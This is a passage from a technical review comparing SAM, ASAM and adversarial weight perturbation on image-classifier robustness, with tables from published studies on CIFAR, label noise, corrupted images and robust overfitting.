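These experiments are stronger evidence against treating flatness as a sign of correctness than against SAM. SAM seeks a low loss on correctly labelled training pictures, so it doesn't favour flat regions where the loss is high. But it measures sharpness only at those pictures, and its objective doesn't specify how far away the boundary should be or what the network should do beyond it. Walter and colleagues summarise their result as local robustness without global robustness, which agrees with the attack tests, where SAM's advantage was clear at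 1/255 and had gone by 5/255.

### Smaller scores as an alternative explanation

SAM may also affect robustness through changes to the network that have little to do with flatness. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, study training sets in which some labels are wrong. They use the chain rule to split the gradient for one picture into two factors:

$$\nabla_w\ell=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f}\cdot\nabla_wf .$$

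The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is. The second, the Jacobian, describes how the output depends on the weights. SAM evaluates both at the disturbed weights, but an experimenter can disturb just one of them. Baek and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, using a separate disturbance for each picture. The table gives the best test accuracy during training:

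| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM on the error factor only | 54.1% |
| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| SAM on both | 69.5% |
| SGD with a penalty on last-layer weights and features | 60.8% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from disturbing the Jacobian. A two-layer linear network, $f=v^\top Wx$ with features $z=Wx$, shows the effect. For a label $t=\pm1$, the disturbance replaces $v$ with $v-t\rho z/\|\nabla f\|$. This adds a term proportional to $-zx^\top$ to the first layer's update, as a penalty on $\tfrac12\|z\|^2$ would. The second layer likewise gets a penalty on $\|v\|^2$. In the ResNet-18, SAM also reduced the size of the last features and the last layer's weights. Adding those penalties directly to SGD recovered about half of SAM's gain. Without label noise, the penalties improved on SGD by only about 1 point, while SAM improved on it by 8, so this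 explanation is incomplete even for clean accuracy.

The Jacobian here is the derivative with respect to the weights, not the picture, and Baek and colleagues didn't test attacks. Smaller weights and features would make the input gradient smaller too. In the two-layer network, though, the distance from a picture to the boundary is

$$\frac{|v^\top Wx|}{\|W^\top v\|},$$

which stays the same if $v$ or $W$ shrinks uniformly. Smaller scores alone can't make a network harder to fool. They do make it less confident, which leaves the attacker with a more useful gradient. That fits the finding that switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the SGD network's accuracy more than the SAM network's, but it doesn't explain why the SAM network was ahead under both attacks.

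### Learning more of the available features

A network can often classify a picture using any of several features, such as a truck's wheels, front or side doors. Networks trained with SGD tend to rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn and neglect the rest. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM counteracts this tendency.

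Springer and colleagues base their explanation on a version of SAM that disturbs only the last layer. The disturbance that raises the loss most reduces the weight on the easy feature, the one that currently predicts the labels best. This has two effects. Pictures that the network gets right only because of the easy feature regain influence on the update, and the hard feature learns in larger steps. In a toy problem with one simple feature and one spiral-shaped feature, each effect alone improved the spiral feature by a similar amount, and together they matched the benefit of last-layer SAM.

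On more realistic data, they froze each trained network and fitted a simple linear classifier to its features to see how well these encoded each property of the picture. The error rates over four runs were:

| Data set | Easy feature, SGD → SAM | Hard feature, SGD → SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 10.9% → 8.7% | 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 11.7% → 7.8% | 21.8% → 19.7% |
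| CIFAR-MNIST (photographs paired with digits) | 0.1% → 0.1% | 12.7% → 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST (clothing paired with digits) | 5.8% → 0.3% | 11.6% → 10.5% |

SAM improved the hard feature every time, although the gains on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST are about the size of the variation between runs. On those two data sets the easy feature improved more than the hard one, so the results are better described as a general improvement in features than as a more even balance between them.

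Relying on more features could help against attacks, because the attacker would have to alter all of them, but it could also hurt. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker exploits the weak features, so a classifier becomes more robust by relying on them less. A tightly wound spiral is similarly fragile, since a small movement takes a point from one arm to the other. Whether SAM's extra features help therefore depends on how easily an attacker can change them. Springer and colleagues tested changes in the data distribution, not attacks.

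## SAM against ASAM: which delivers more robustness

At the same radius, SAM protects a classifier against adversarial attacks much better than ASAM does. This doesn't show that SAM is the better method, because the same radius usually perturbs the weights much less in ASAM. ASAM is slightly ahead in most results on corrupted images and wrong training labels, but those comparisons also have problems.

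### Attacks at equal radii

Zhang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SAM, ASAM and ESAM, a variant of SAM that saves computation by sharing calculations and using only part of the data. They ran each method at radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255, and with StAdv, which warps the image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, StAdv | Success rate, AutoAttack | Success rate, StAdv |
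|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 66% | 63% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.4% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 50% | 52% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 54.9% | 45% | 42% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 94.5% | 58.4% | 55.8% | 38% | 41% |
| ESAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.2% | 53.1% | 48.2% | 44% | 49% |
| ESAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.6% | 49.6% | 46% | 48% |
| ESAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 94.4% | 53.6% | 49.3% | 43% | 48% |
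| ASAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.4% | 39.9% | 34.7% | 58% | 64% |
| ASAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 95.5% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 58% | 63% |
| ASAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 95.7% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 54% | 62% |

At $\rho=0.5$, SAM's robust accuracy is 14.2 points higher than ASAM's under AutoAttack and 19.2 points higher under StAdv, while its clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower. ASAM still clearly improves on SGD under AutoAttack, but under StAdv it is never more than 1.4 points ahead and is slightly behind at the smallest radius.

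For SAM at $\rho=0.3$, the table uses the 47.8% from the paper's main results instead of the doubtful 57.8%. The 58.4% at $\rho=0.5$ is less certain. It is 6.6 points higher than the result at $\rho=0.4$, but this is plausible because the same increase in radius added 4.7 points on CIFAR-100. These doubts don't affect the results at $\rho=0.4$, where SAM leads ASAM by 11.4 points under AutoAttack and 19.3 under StAdv.

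SAM reaches 54.9% and 55.8% against StAdv, higher than the 49.6% that Zhang and colleagues credit to ESAM as the best result in the same comparison. ESAM's robust accuracy hardly changes with the radius. Under AutoAttack, ESAM is ahead of SAM at 0.3, level at 0.4 and behind at 0.5.

### How much of SAM's lead comes from a larger disturbance

ASAM takes shorter steps than SAM at the same radius, so the usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 0.05 for SAM and 0.5 for ASAM. Zhang and colleagues ran SAM at six to ten times its usual radius, but ran ASAM only at 0.5 or below. If the ten-to-one ratio holds at larger radii, SAM at 0.5 corresponds to ASAM at 5.

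The clean accuracies also suggest that ASAM's perturbation was weaker than SAM's. SAM's clean accuracy peaks at 95.5% at $\rho=0.2$ and falls to 94.5% at $\rho=0.5$, as we would expect when the perturbation becomes too strong. ASAM's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under both attacks are still rising at $\rho=0.5$.

ASAM at $\rho=0.5$ performs very similarly to SAM at $\rho=0.1$, which has 95.4% clean accuracy and 43.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack success rate is 54% for both. Much of the 14-point difference between the methods at equal radii may therefore come from the size of the weight perturbation.

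The StAdv results fit this explanation less well. SAM at $\rho=0.1$ has 39.3% robust accuracy under StAdv, 2.7 points above ASAM at $\rho=0.5$. The standard deviations between runs are below half a point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. No single conversion between the radii makes the two methods match under both attacks. ASAM may protect less against warped images because it mostly perturbs the large weights, but this is a guess.

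The two methods can also be compared at the radius where each has its highest clean accuracy, which is $\rho=0.2$ for SAM (95.5%) and $\rho=0.5$ for ASAM (95.7%). At these radii, SAM is ahead by 3.9 points under AutoAttack and 7.6 under StAdv. SAM is therefore the better choice among the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, but ASAM might match it at a larger radius.

### Equal radii also reverse the ranking on clean images

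The same problem appears in tests of clean accuracy, where there is more data. *Preconditioned Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Li and Giannakis, 2025) used the same radius for SAM and ASAM, for instance 0.1 on CIFAR-10. *SAMSON* (Mordido, Henwood and colleagues, 2022) used the usual radius from each method's original paper. The table compares their results with those of Kwon and colleagues, who introduced ASAM, and Wang and colleagues, who either tuned each method or used its recommended settings. Each case is one network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

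| Study | Radii | Cases where ASAM is ahead of SAM | ASAM's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and Giannakis | Equal | 0 of 8 | −1.88 to −0.17 |
| Kwon and colleagues | ASAM's at least ten times SAM's | 16 of 16 | 0.13 to 2.28 |
| Mordido and colleagues | ASAM's ten times SAM's | 10 of 10 | 0.05 to 2.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | Tuned or recommended | 6 of 6 | 0.01 to 0.51 |

SAM delivers more robustness than ASAM in every comparison at equal radii, but less in every comparison where each method has its own radius. Many of the differences are too small to mean much individually, but the reversal is consistent. At equal radii on CIFAR-10, ASAM achieved only about a quarter to a third of SAM's gain over SGD.

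The comparison by Kwon and colleagues is biased the other way, in favour of ASAM. They tuned ASAM's radius but took SAM's from Foret and colleagues, who had computed a separate perturbation for every 32 images. Kwon and colleagues mostly computed one for every 128, which makes SAM milder at the same radius. SAM might have done better if they had tuned its radius too. This may be why SAM trails ASAM by less in the results of Wang and colleagues.

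Zhang, Li and Giannakis explain ASAM's need for a larger radius with a bound on how fast training converges. The bound contains the product $\rho D_0$, where $D_0$ is 1 for SAM and the size of the largest weight for ASAM. They say that $D_0$ is typically below 1 when ASAM converges, so ASAM can use a larger $\rho$ without weakening the bound. This doesn't show that a larger radius helps. ASAM's shorter disturbance is a more direct explanation.

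The accuracy of the straight-line approximation of the loss depends on how far the weights actually move. ASAM's larger radius mainly makes up for its shorter steps, so it may reduce that accuracy less than they fear.

### Corrupted images

SAM did better than ASAM under attack, but ASAM was four points more accurate on corrupted images in the CIFAR-10-C test by Zhang and colleagues, at $\rho=0.3$. However, all the accuracies in that test are implausibly low, and both methods again used the same radius.

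More credible figures exist for each method separately. Ueno and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ASAM at $\rho=0.5$ and measured 78.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 53.4% on CIFAR-100-C. Chen and Zhou trained the same kind of network with SAM and measured 76.6% and 51.5%. Both groups averaged over 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Higher clean accuracy can't explain ASAM's lead on CIFAR-100-C, because the ASAM network scored lower on clean CIFAR-100 images (79.9%) than Chen and Zhou's SAM network (80.9%).

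These leads of 1.6 and 1.9 points come from comparing results across laboratories with different training settings. SAM's own results vary by nearly as much. Aizawa and Hayashi's ResNet-18, also trained with SAM, scored 0.8 points lower than Chen and Zhou's on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 points lower on CIFAR-100-C, although it was tested on fewer kinds of corruption. ASAM may have a small advantage on corrupted images, but showing this would require testing both methods in the same experiment.

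### Wrong labels in the training set

Kwon and colleagues compared the methods on training sets with wrong labels. They replaced 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, trained a ResNet-32, and tested it on correctly labelled pictures. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Wrong labels | SGD | SAM | ASAM | ASAM's lead over SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
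| 0% | 94.50 ± 0.11 | 94.80 ± 0.12 | 94.88 ± 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 91.32 ± 0.23 | 92.94 ± 0.12 | 93.21 ± 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 87.68 ± 0.05 | 90.62 ± 0.18 | 90.89 ± 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 82.50 ± 0.30 | 86.58 ± 0.30 | 87.41 ± 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 68.35 ± 0.85 | 69.92 ± 0.98 | 67.69 ± 1.34 | −2.23 |

ASAM performs best with up to 60% of labels wrong, but its lead over SAM is much smaller than SAM's lead over SGD, which is 4.1 points at 60%. At 80%, ASAM falls below SAM and slightly below SGD. Results at that level vary so much between runs that the difference from SGD could easily be chance, and with three runs even the difference from SAM is uncertain.

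Kwon and colleagues report the highest test accuracy each network reached during training. A network trained on wrong labels often does best partway through, then gets worse as it memorises them. The figures therefore show the accuracy possible if training stops at the best point, and the finished networks could rank differently. Kwon and colleagues also used the radii chosen for clean data, which may not be the best when most labels are wrong.

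### Noise in the weights after training

Mordido and colleagues tested the methods on a disturbance much closer to the one the methods use in training. Some energy-saving chips store each weight as an electrical conductance, which is never quite accurate. To imitate this error, the researchers multiplied every weight of a trained network by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.4.

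The methods were also tuned separately, with SAM tried at radii from 0.05 to 0.5 and ASAM at radii from 0.5 to 2. The radii that best balanced accuracy and resistance to noise were usually 0.05 or 0.1 for SAM and 0.5 or 1 for ASAM, again a ten-to-one ratio. Both methods kept much more accuracy than SGD, and ASAM generally kept more than SAM.

ASAM should do well in this test because the noise is proportional to each weight's size, like the perturbation ASAM applies during training. The result is useful for anyone deploying a network on such hardware, but the test doesn't measure how the methods compare when the input image changes.

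### A fairer test

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give ASAM the same length of disturbance as SAM. Another is to give it the same predicted rise in the loss. With $g$ for the gradient and $T$ for ASAM's matrix of weight sizes, the quantities are:

| | Length of the disturbance | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | $\rho_S$ | $\rho_S\,\lVert g\rVert$ |
| ASAM | $\rho_A\,\lVert T^2g\rVert/\lVert Tg\rVert$ | $\rho_A\,\lVert Tg\rVert$ |

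Setting the two entries in a column equal gives the ASAM radius that matches a given SAM radius:

$$\text{equal length: }\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_S}=\frac{\|Tg\|}{\|T^2g\|},\qquad \text{equal predicted rise: }\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_S}=\frac{\|g\|}{\|Tg\|}.$$

The second ratio is never smaller than the first, because SAM's direction gives the largest predicted rise in loss for its length. In the earlier two-weight example, with weights 2 and 0.25, the first ratio is 0.70 and the second is 2.85, so to match SAM at $\rho=0.1$, ASAM would need a radius of 0.07 by the first ratio and 0.285 by the second. In a real network both ratios also change during training, so no fixed conversion is exactly right.

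It is therefore better to compare the methods over a range of radii. SAM could run from 0.05 to 0.5 and ASAM from 0.5 to 5, with the average length and predicted rise recorded for every run. Plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy gives one curve for each method. If SAM's curve lies above ASAM's at every level of clean accuracy, SAM is better however we convert the radii. If the curves coincide, the choice of method matters less than the choice of radius. Any single best radius should be chosen on separate validation images, because choosing it on the test images inflates the result.

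The attack needs to be set up as carefully as the training. Zhang and colleagues tested SAM at $\rho=0.4$ with PGD on CIFAR-10 and reported 58.6% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. Wang and colleagues repeated the test and got 64.3%, taking the attack's step size from the published code because Zhang and colleagues had not stated it. This 5.7-point gap is larger than many of the differences between training methods. AutoAttack is a better choice because its standard version leaves fewer settings to the experimenter.

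The same test shows that changing the size of the disturbance can affect robustness even when its direction stays the same. LE-SAM, which fixes the predicted rise in the loss instead of the radius, had robust accuracy 0.8 to 2.5 points higher than SAM's. Wang and colleagues used a different loss budget for each data set but kept SAM at the radius Zhang and colleagues suggested, so part of this gain may come from tuning.

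The attack budgets should range from well below 1/255 to at least 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$, because SAM's advantage over SGD shrinks quickly as the budget grows. If the standard deviation between runs is half a point, three runs per method give a standard error of about 0.4 points on the difference, which is enough to confirm a 14-point lead but not a one-point lead. Ten runs reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points. Both methods should also start from the same weights, use the same augmentation, and compute their perturbations on groups of examples of the same size.

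### Choosing a method and a radius

SAM and ASAM reach similar clean accuracy when each uses a suitable radius, with ASAM slightly ahead on CIFAR. The radii from the original papers are sensible starting points. A radius tuned for one method needs retuning for the other.

The evidence for resistance to very small attacks is stronger for SAM than for ASAM, but SAM's radius should be larger than usual. The best radius depends on the data. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 added 4.5 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack without lowering clean accuracy. Raising it further to 0.4 added another 3.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-100, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 added 5.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. These results come from one network architecture, so other architectures need their own search for the best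 radius. For ASAM, radii well above 0.5 are also worth trying.

Searching for a radius adds to the computation either method needs. Five complete SAM runs take about as much computation as one run of adversarial training with ten-step PGD. ESAM may be a reasonable compromise, since at radii of 0.3 and 0.4 it resisted AutoAttack about as well as SAM or better.

Crawford and colleagues found that SAM defends poorly against attacks much larger than 1/255. Even against smaller attacks, adversarial training with a small perturbation budget protects far better. SAM therefore makes most sense on data such as CIFAR-100, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by several points, and only if attacks are rare. For corrupted images, data augmentation is worth trying before either method.

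## Disturbing weights and inputs together

Zhang and colleagues present SAM as a substitute for adversarial training, but a training method can also disturb the weights and the input images in the same step. The best-known method that does this is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which helps adversarial training mainly by reducing a form of overfitting that is rare in ordinary training.

### Robust overfitting

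In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or holds steady as the network fits its training images more closely. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then falls. They call this robust overfitting.

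| Data | Attack budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch instead of the last. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES, a newer variant that penalises differences between the predictions on a clean picture and on its attacked version. TRADES also depends on early stopping, since its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Weight penalties and data augmentation did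 no better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled pictures did better, but only at some epochs.

### Adversarial weight perturbation step by step

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, plotted the attacked loss, meaning the loss on pictures after an attack, as they moved the weights in random directions. It was flat before robust overfitting began and grew sharper as test robustness fell. AWP tries to keep it flat:

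$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L(w+v;x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

Here $w_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $v_l$ is the disturbance to that layer, and $\gamma$ limits the disturbance as a fraction of the layer's norm. Each picture gets its own $\delta_i$, but the whole batch shares one $v$. With the default settings, one update has three steps:

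1. Attack every picture in the batch with ten steps of PGD at the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient $g_l$ of the attacked loss for each layer, and move the layer by $v_l=\gamma\|w_l\|\,g_l/\|g_l\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at $w+v$ on the same attacked pictures, then remove $v$ and apply this gradient to $w$.

Each update of ten-step adversarial training takes eleven gradient computations, and AWP adds a twelfth. Wu and colleagues put the extra training time at about 8%. Using five or ten steps to find $v$ made almost no difference to robustness.

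The last two steps are SAM's two gradient computations on attacked images, so AWP flattens the attacked loss, whereas SAM flattens the clean loss. SAM sets one length, $\rho$, for the disturbance to the whole network, and the layers with the largest gradients get most of it. AWP moves every layer by the same fraction $\gamma$ of its norm, 0.5% or 1% in the main experiments. The total length of its disturbance is $\gamma\|w\|$, for instance 0.1 when $\gamma=0.005$ and the weights have a norm of 20.

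AWP scales its disturbance separately for each layer, so, like ASAM, it is unaffected when whole layers are rescaled. But it doesn't use a separate scale for each weight, as ASAM does, so rescaling a single unit still changes the size of the disturbance relative to that unit's weights.

### What AWP adds to adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs with and without AWP and attacked it with twenty steps of PGD, using budgets of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 128/255 in $\ell_2$. Each cell gives the figure for plain adversarial training, then for AWP.

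| Data and norm | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Final clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 53.4 → 59.1 | 44.5 → 55.9 | 89.9 → 92.6 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 66.9 → 72.6 | 65.0 → 67.7 | 93.3 → 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.8 → 55.4 | 44.4 → 54.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 69.2 → 72.7 | 65.9 → 72.1 | 89.0 → 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 27.2 → 30.7 | 20.8 → 30.3 | 54.6 → 54.4 |
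| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 41.3 → 45.6 | 35.3 → 44.7 | 60.5 → 64.4 |

On CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$, AWP adds 10.3 points at the end of training but only 2.6 points if both networks stop at their best epoch. Early stopping alone would therefore have provided about three quarters of the gain. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. However, AWP doesn't always suppress it. On SVHN in $\ell_2$, its robust accuracy fell by almost five points after the peak, a larger drop than with plain adversarial training.

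Flattening the loss too much can reduce robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 0.02, they got the flattest loss under attack and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but robustness fell on both sets. *Robust Weight Perturbation* likewise reports that small disturbances raise the best robust accuracy and large ones lower it. Its explanation is that the network has to use some of its capacity to withstand weight changes.

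Under AutoAttack at 8/255, AWP improved five adversarial training methods on larger networks by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The method that trains on extra unlabelled images gained the least.

Zhang and colleagues describe AWP as a combination of SAM and adversarial training, and compare the three methods on CIFAR-10. They test every network with AutoAttack at their small $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
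|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% | 54% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 45% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 5.9% |
| AWP, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 82.0% | 80.1% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 4.9% |
| AWP, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 89.7% | 86.3% | 3.8% |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, AWP lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, although it more than halves the attack success rate. Under $\ell_2$, it improves both accuracies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that disturbing weights and inputs together makes the learning problem harder, which would explain the drop in clean accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ but not the gains under $\ell_2$. The clean accuracies match the pattern Wu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

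Compared with SAM at $\rho=0.4$, the $\ell_2$ AWP network is 5.0 points less accurate on clean pictures and 34.5 points more accurate under attack.

### Flatness of the attacked loss and robustness

Wu and colleagues judged flatness by looking at plots. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with many variants of adversarial training, including AWP, TRADES, extra unlabelled pictures, label noise and stronger weight decay. By default they trained every network to the end, so that robust overfitting could show. Their average-case measure is

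$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w+v;x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w;x+\delta,y),$$

where $v$ is a random disturbance with $\|v_l\|\le\xi\|w_l\|$ in every layer. They set $\xi=0.5$ and averaged over ten disturbances, repeating the attack on the pictures each time, because pictures attacked for the original weights would understate the loss. The worst-case measure searches for the most harmful $v$ and $\delta$ together, with a much smaller limit of $\xi=0.00075$. Limiting the disturbance relative to each layer makes both measures immune to the rescaling of whole layers. In one of their networks, such rescaling cut the top Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505.

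Average-case sharpness correlated strongly with the loss on attacked test images, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.85 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.87. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the Spearman coefficient compares only their rankings. For worst-case sharpness, which AWP is meant to reduce, the Pearson coefficient was only 0.54. Stutz and colleagues point out that the worst-case measure depends more on $\xi$ and is harder to compare between methods. It is also noisy, since retraining the same baseline changed it from 6.5 to 5.1.

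Some of their results are below. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. Entropy-SGD is an older optimiser designed to find flat minima, and weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training. Sharpness was measured at the end of training.

| Training | Final robust accuracy | With early stopping | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
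| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| With Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| With AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With extra unlabelled pictures | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

AWP's lead over plain adversarial training is 8.5 points at the end of training but 1.0 point with early stopping. Entropy-SGD gives the flattest network in the table by the average-case measure, yet with early stopping it does worse than plain adversarial training. Weight averaging does better without being flatter. Much of the correlation therefore seems to come from how far each network had overfitted by the end of training. Flatness is still a useful sign of robust overfitting, but a weaker guide to which method gives the best network.

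The correlation is also with the loss under attack, not with robust accuracy. Once the loss exceeds about 2.3, the value for guessing among ten classes, lowering it mostly makes wrong answers less confident rather than correct. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, nearly halved average-case sharpness but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

### Why SAM can help when clean flatness predicts so little

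Stutz and colleagues say that flatness of the clean loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness. In their networks, average-case flatness of the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with the loss under attack. Many of the more robust networks were also flat by the worst-case measure on clean images, but that measure didn't clearly separate them from less robust ones. Yet SAM, which flattens only the clean loss, makes small attacks less successful.

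The two results apply to different networks and different attacks. Stutz and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks at 8/255, whereas SAM's gains come from comparing it with SGD at about 1/255. For small budgets, the attacked loss is roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w;x+\delta,y)\approx L(w;x,y)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(w;x,y)\|_1 .$$

SAM limits how much the first term rises when the weights move, but it does not directly limit the second, which grows with the attack budget. A network can therefore have a flat clean loss and a sharp attacked loss, and this difference matters more at 8/255 than at 1/255. In the test by Crawford and colleagues, SAM's robust accuracy at 8/255 was no better than SGD's, as we would expect if clean flatness is only weakly related to resistance to attacks of that size.

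The approximation explains why the findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that flatness causes SAM's gain at small budgets. Testing that would require measuring the sharpness of the attacked loss in SAM and SGD networks at several budgets.

### Use in recent work and in the leading robust models

Researchers still use AWP. *SAFE* (2026) applies it to brain-signal classifiers that several parties train together without sharing their data. Each party adds AWP to its adversarial training, with the usual limit on how far each layer's weights are perturbed. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes AWP in work on fine-tuning vision-language models. *GRAPE* (2026) borrows the idea of stabilising training around the current weights, but also enlarges the network during training. All three papers draw on AWP rather than on the original SAM or ASAM.

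*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about flatness. It studies a separate failure, in which a network trained with one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. The training loss is nearly flat along the line from the robust weights to the collapsed ones, so the weights can drift between them with little effect on the loss. The paper proposes keeping a running average of the weights in the robust region and resetting the network to it.

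The leading robust classifiers don't appear to rely on any of these methods. RobustBench ranks classifiers by their lowest robust accuracy under any known attack. In April 2026, classifiers from Bartoldson and colleagues and from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) led its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings at 8/255. The table compares them with the best entries from the AWP paper and from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), whose method builds on TRADES and AWP.

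| Source | Uses AWP | CIFAR-10 rank and robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 rank and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Not listed | 1st, 73.71% | No entry |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | Not listed | 5th, 70.69% | 1st, 42.66% |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | 33rd, 60.04% | 30th, 28.86% |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy* | Yes | 40th, 57.81% | 18th, 31.85% |

A modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but it ranks second because an attack adapted to its design lowers the score to 73.10%. The rankings may also miss recent progress, since Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry in this category dated after 2024. However, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same two leaders.

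Both leading recipes combine TRADES with weight averaging and millions of synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. AWP, SAM and ASAM aren't among the listed training settings for either recipe. The leading networks are larger than the AWP ones, but size doesn't explain the whole difference. With 20 million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 from Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 67.31% on CIFAR-10, 7.3 points higher than the AWP network of the same design.

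Wang, Pang and colleagues report that their synthetic images eliminate robust overfitting, the main problem that AWP addresses. This is consistent with AWP's gain of only half a point when training already used extra images. Without extra data, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports robust accuracy more than 1.2 points above AWP's, using a different loss, weight averaging and a slightly larger network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves adversarial training by aligning the classifier's internal features with those of diffusion models.
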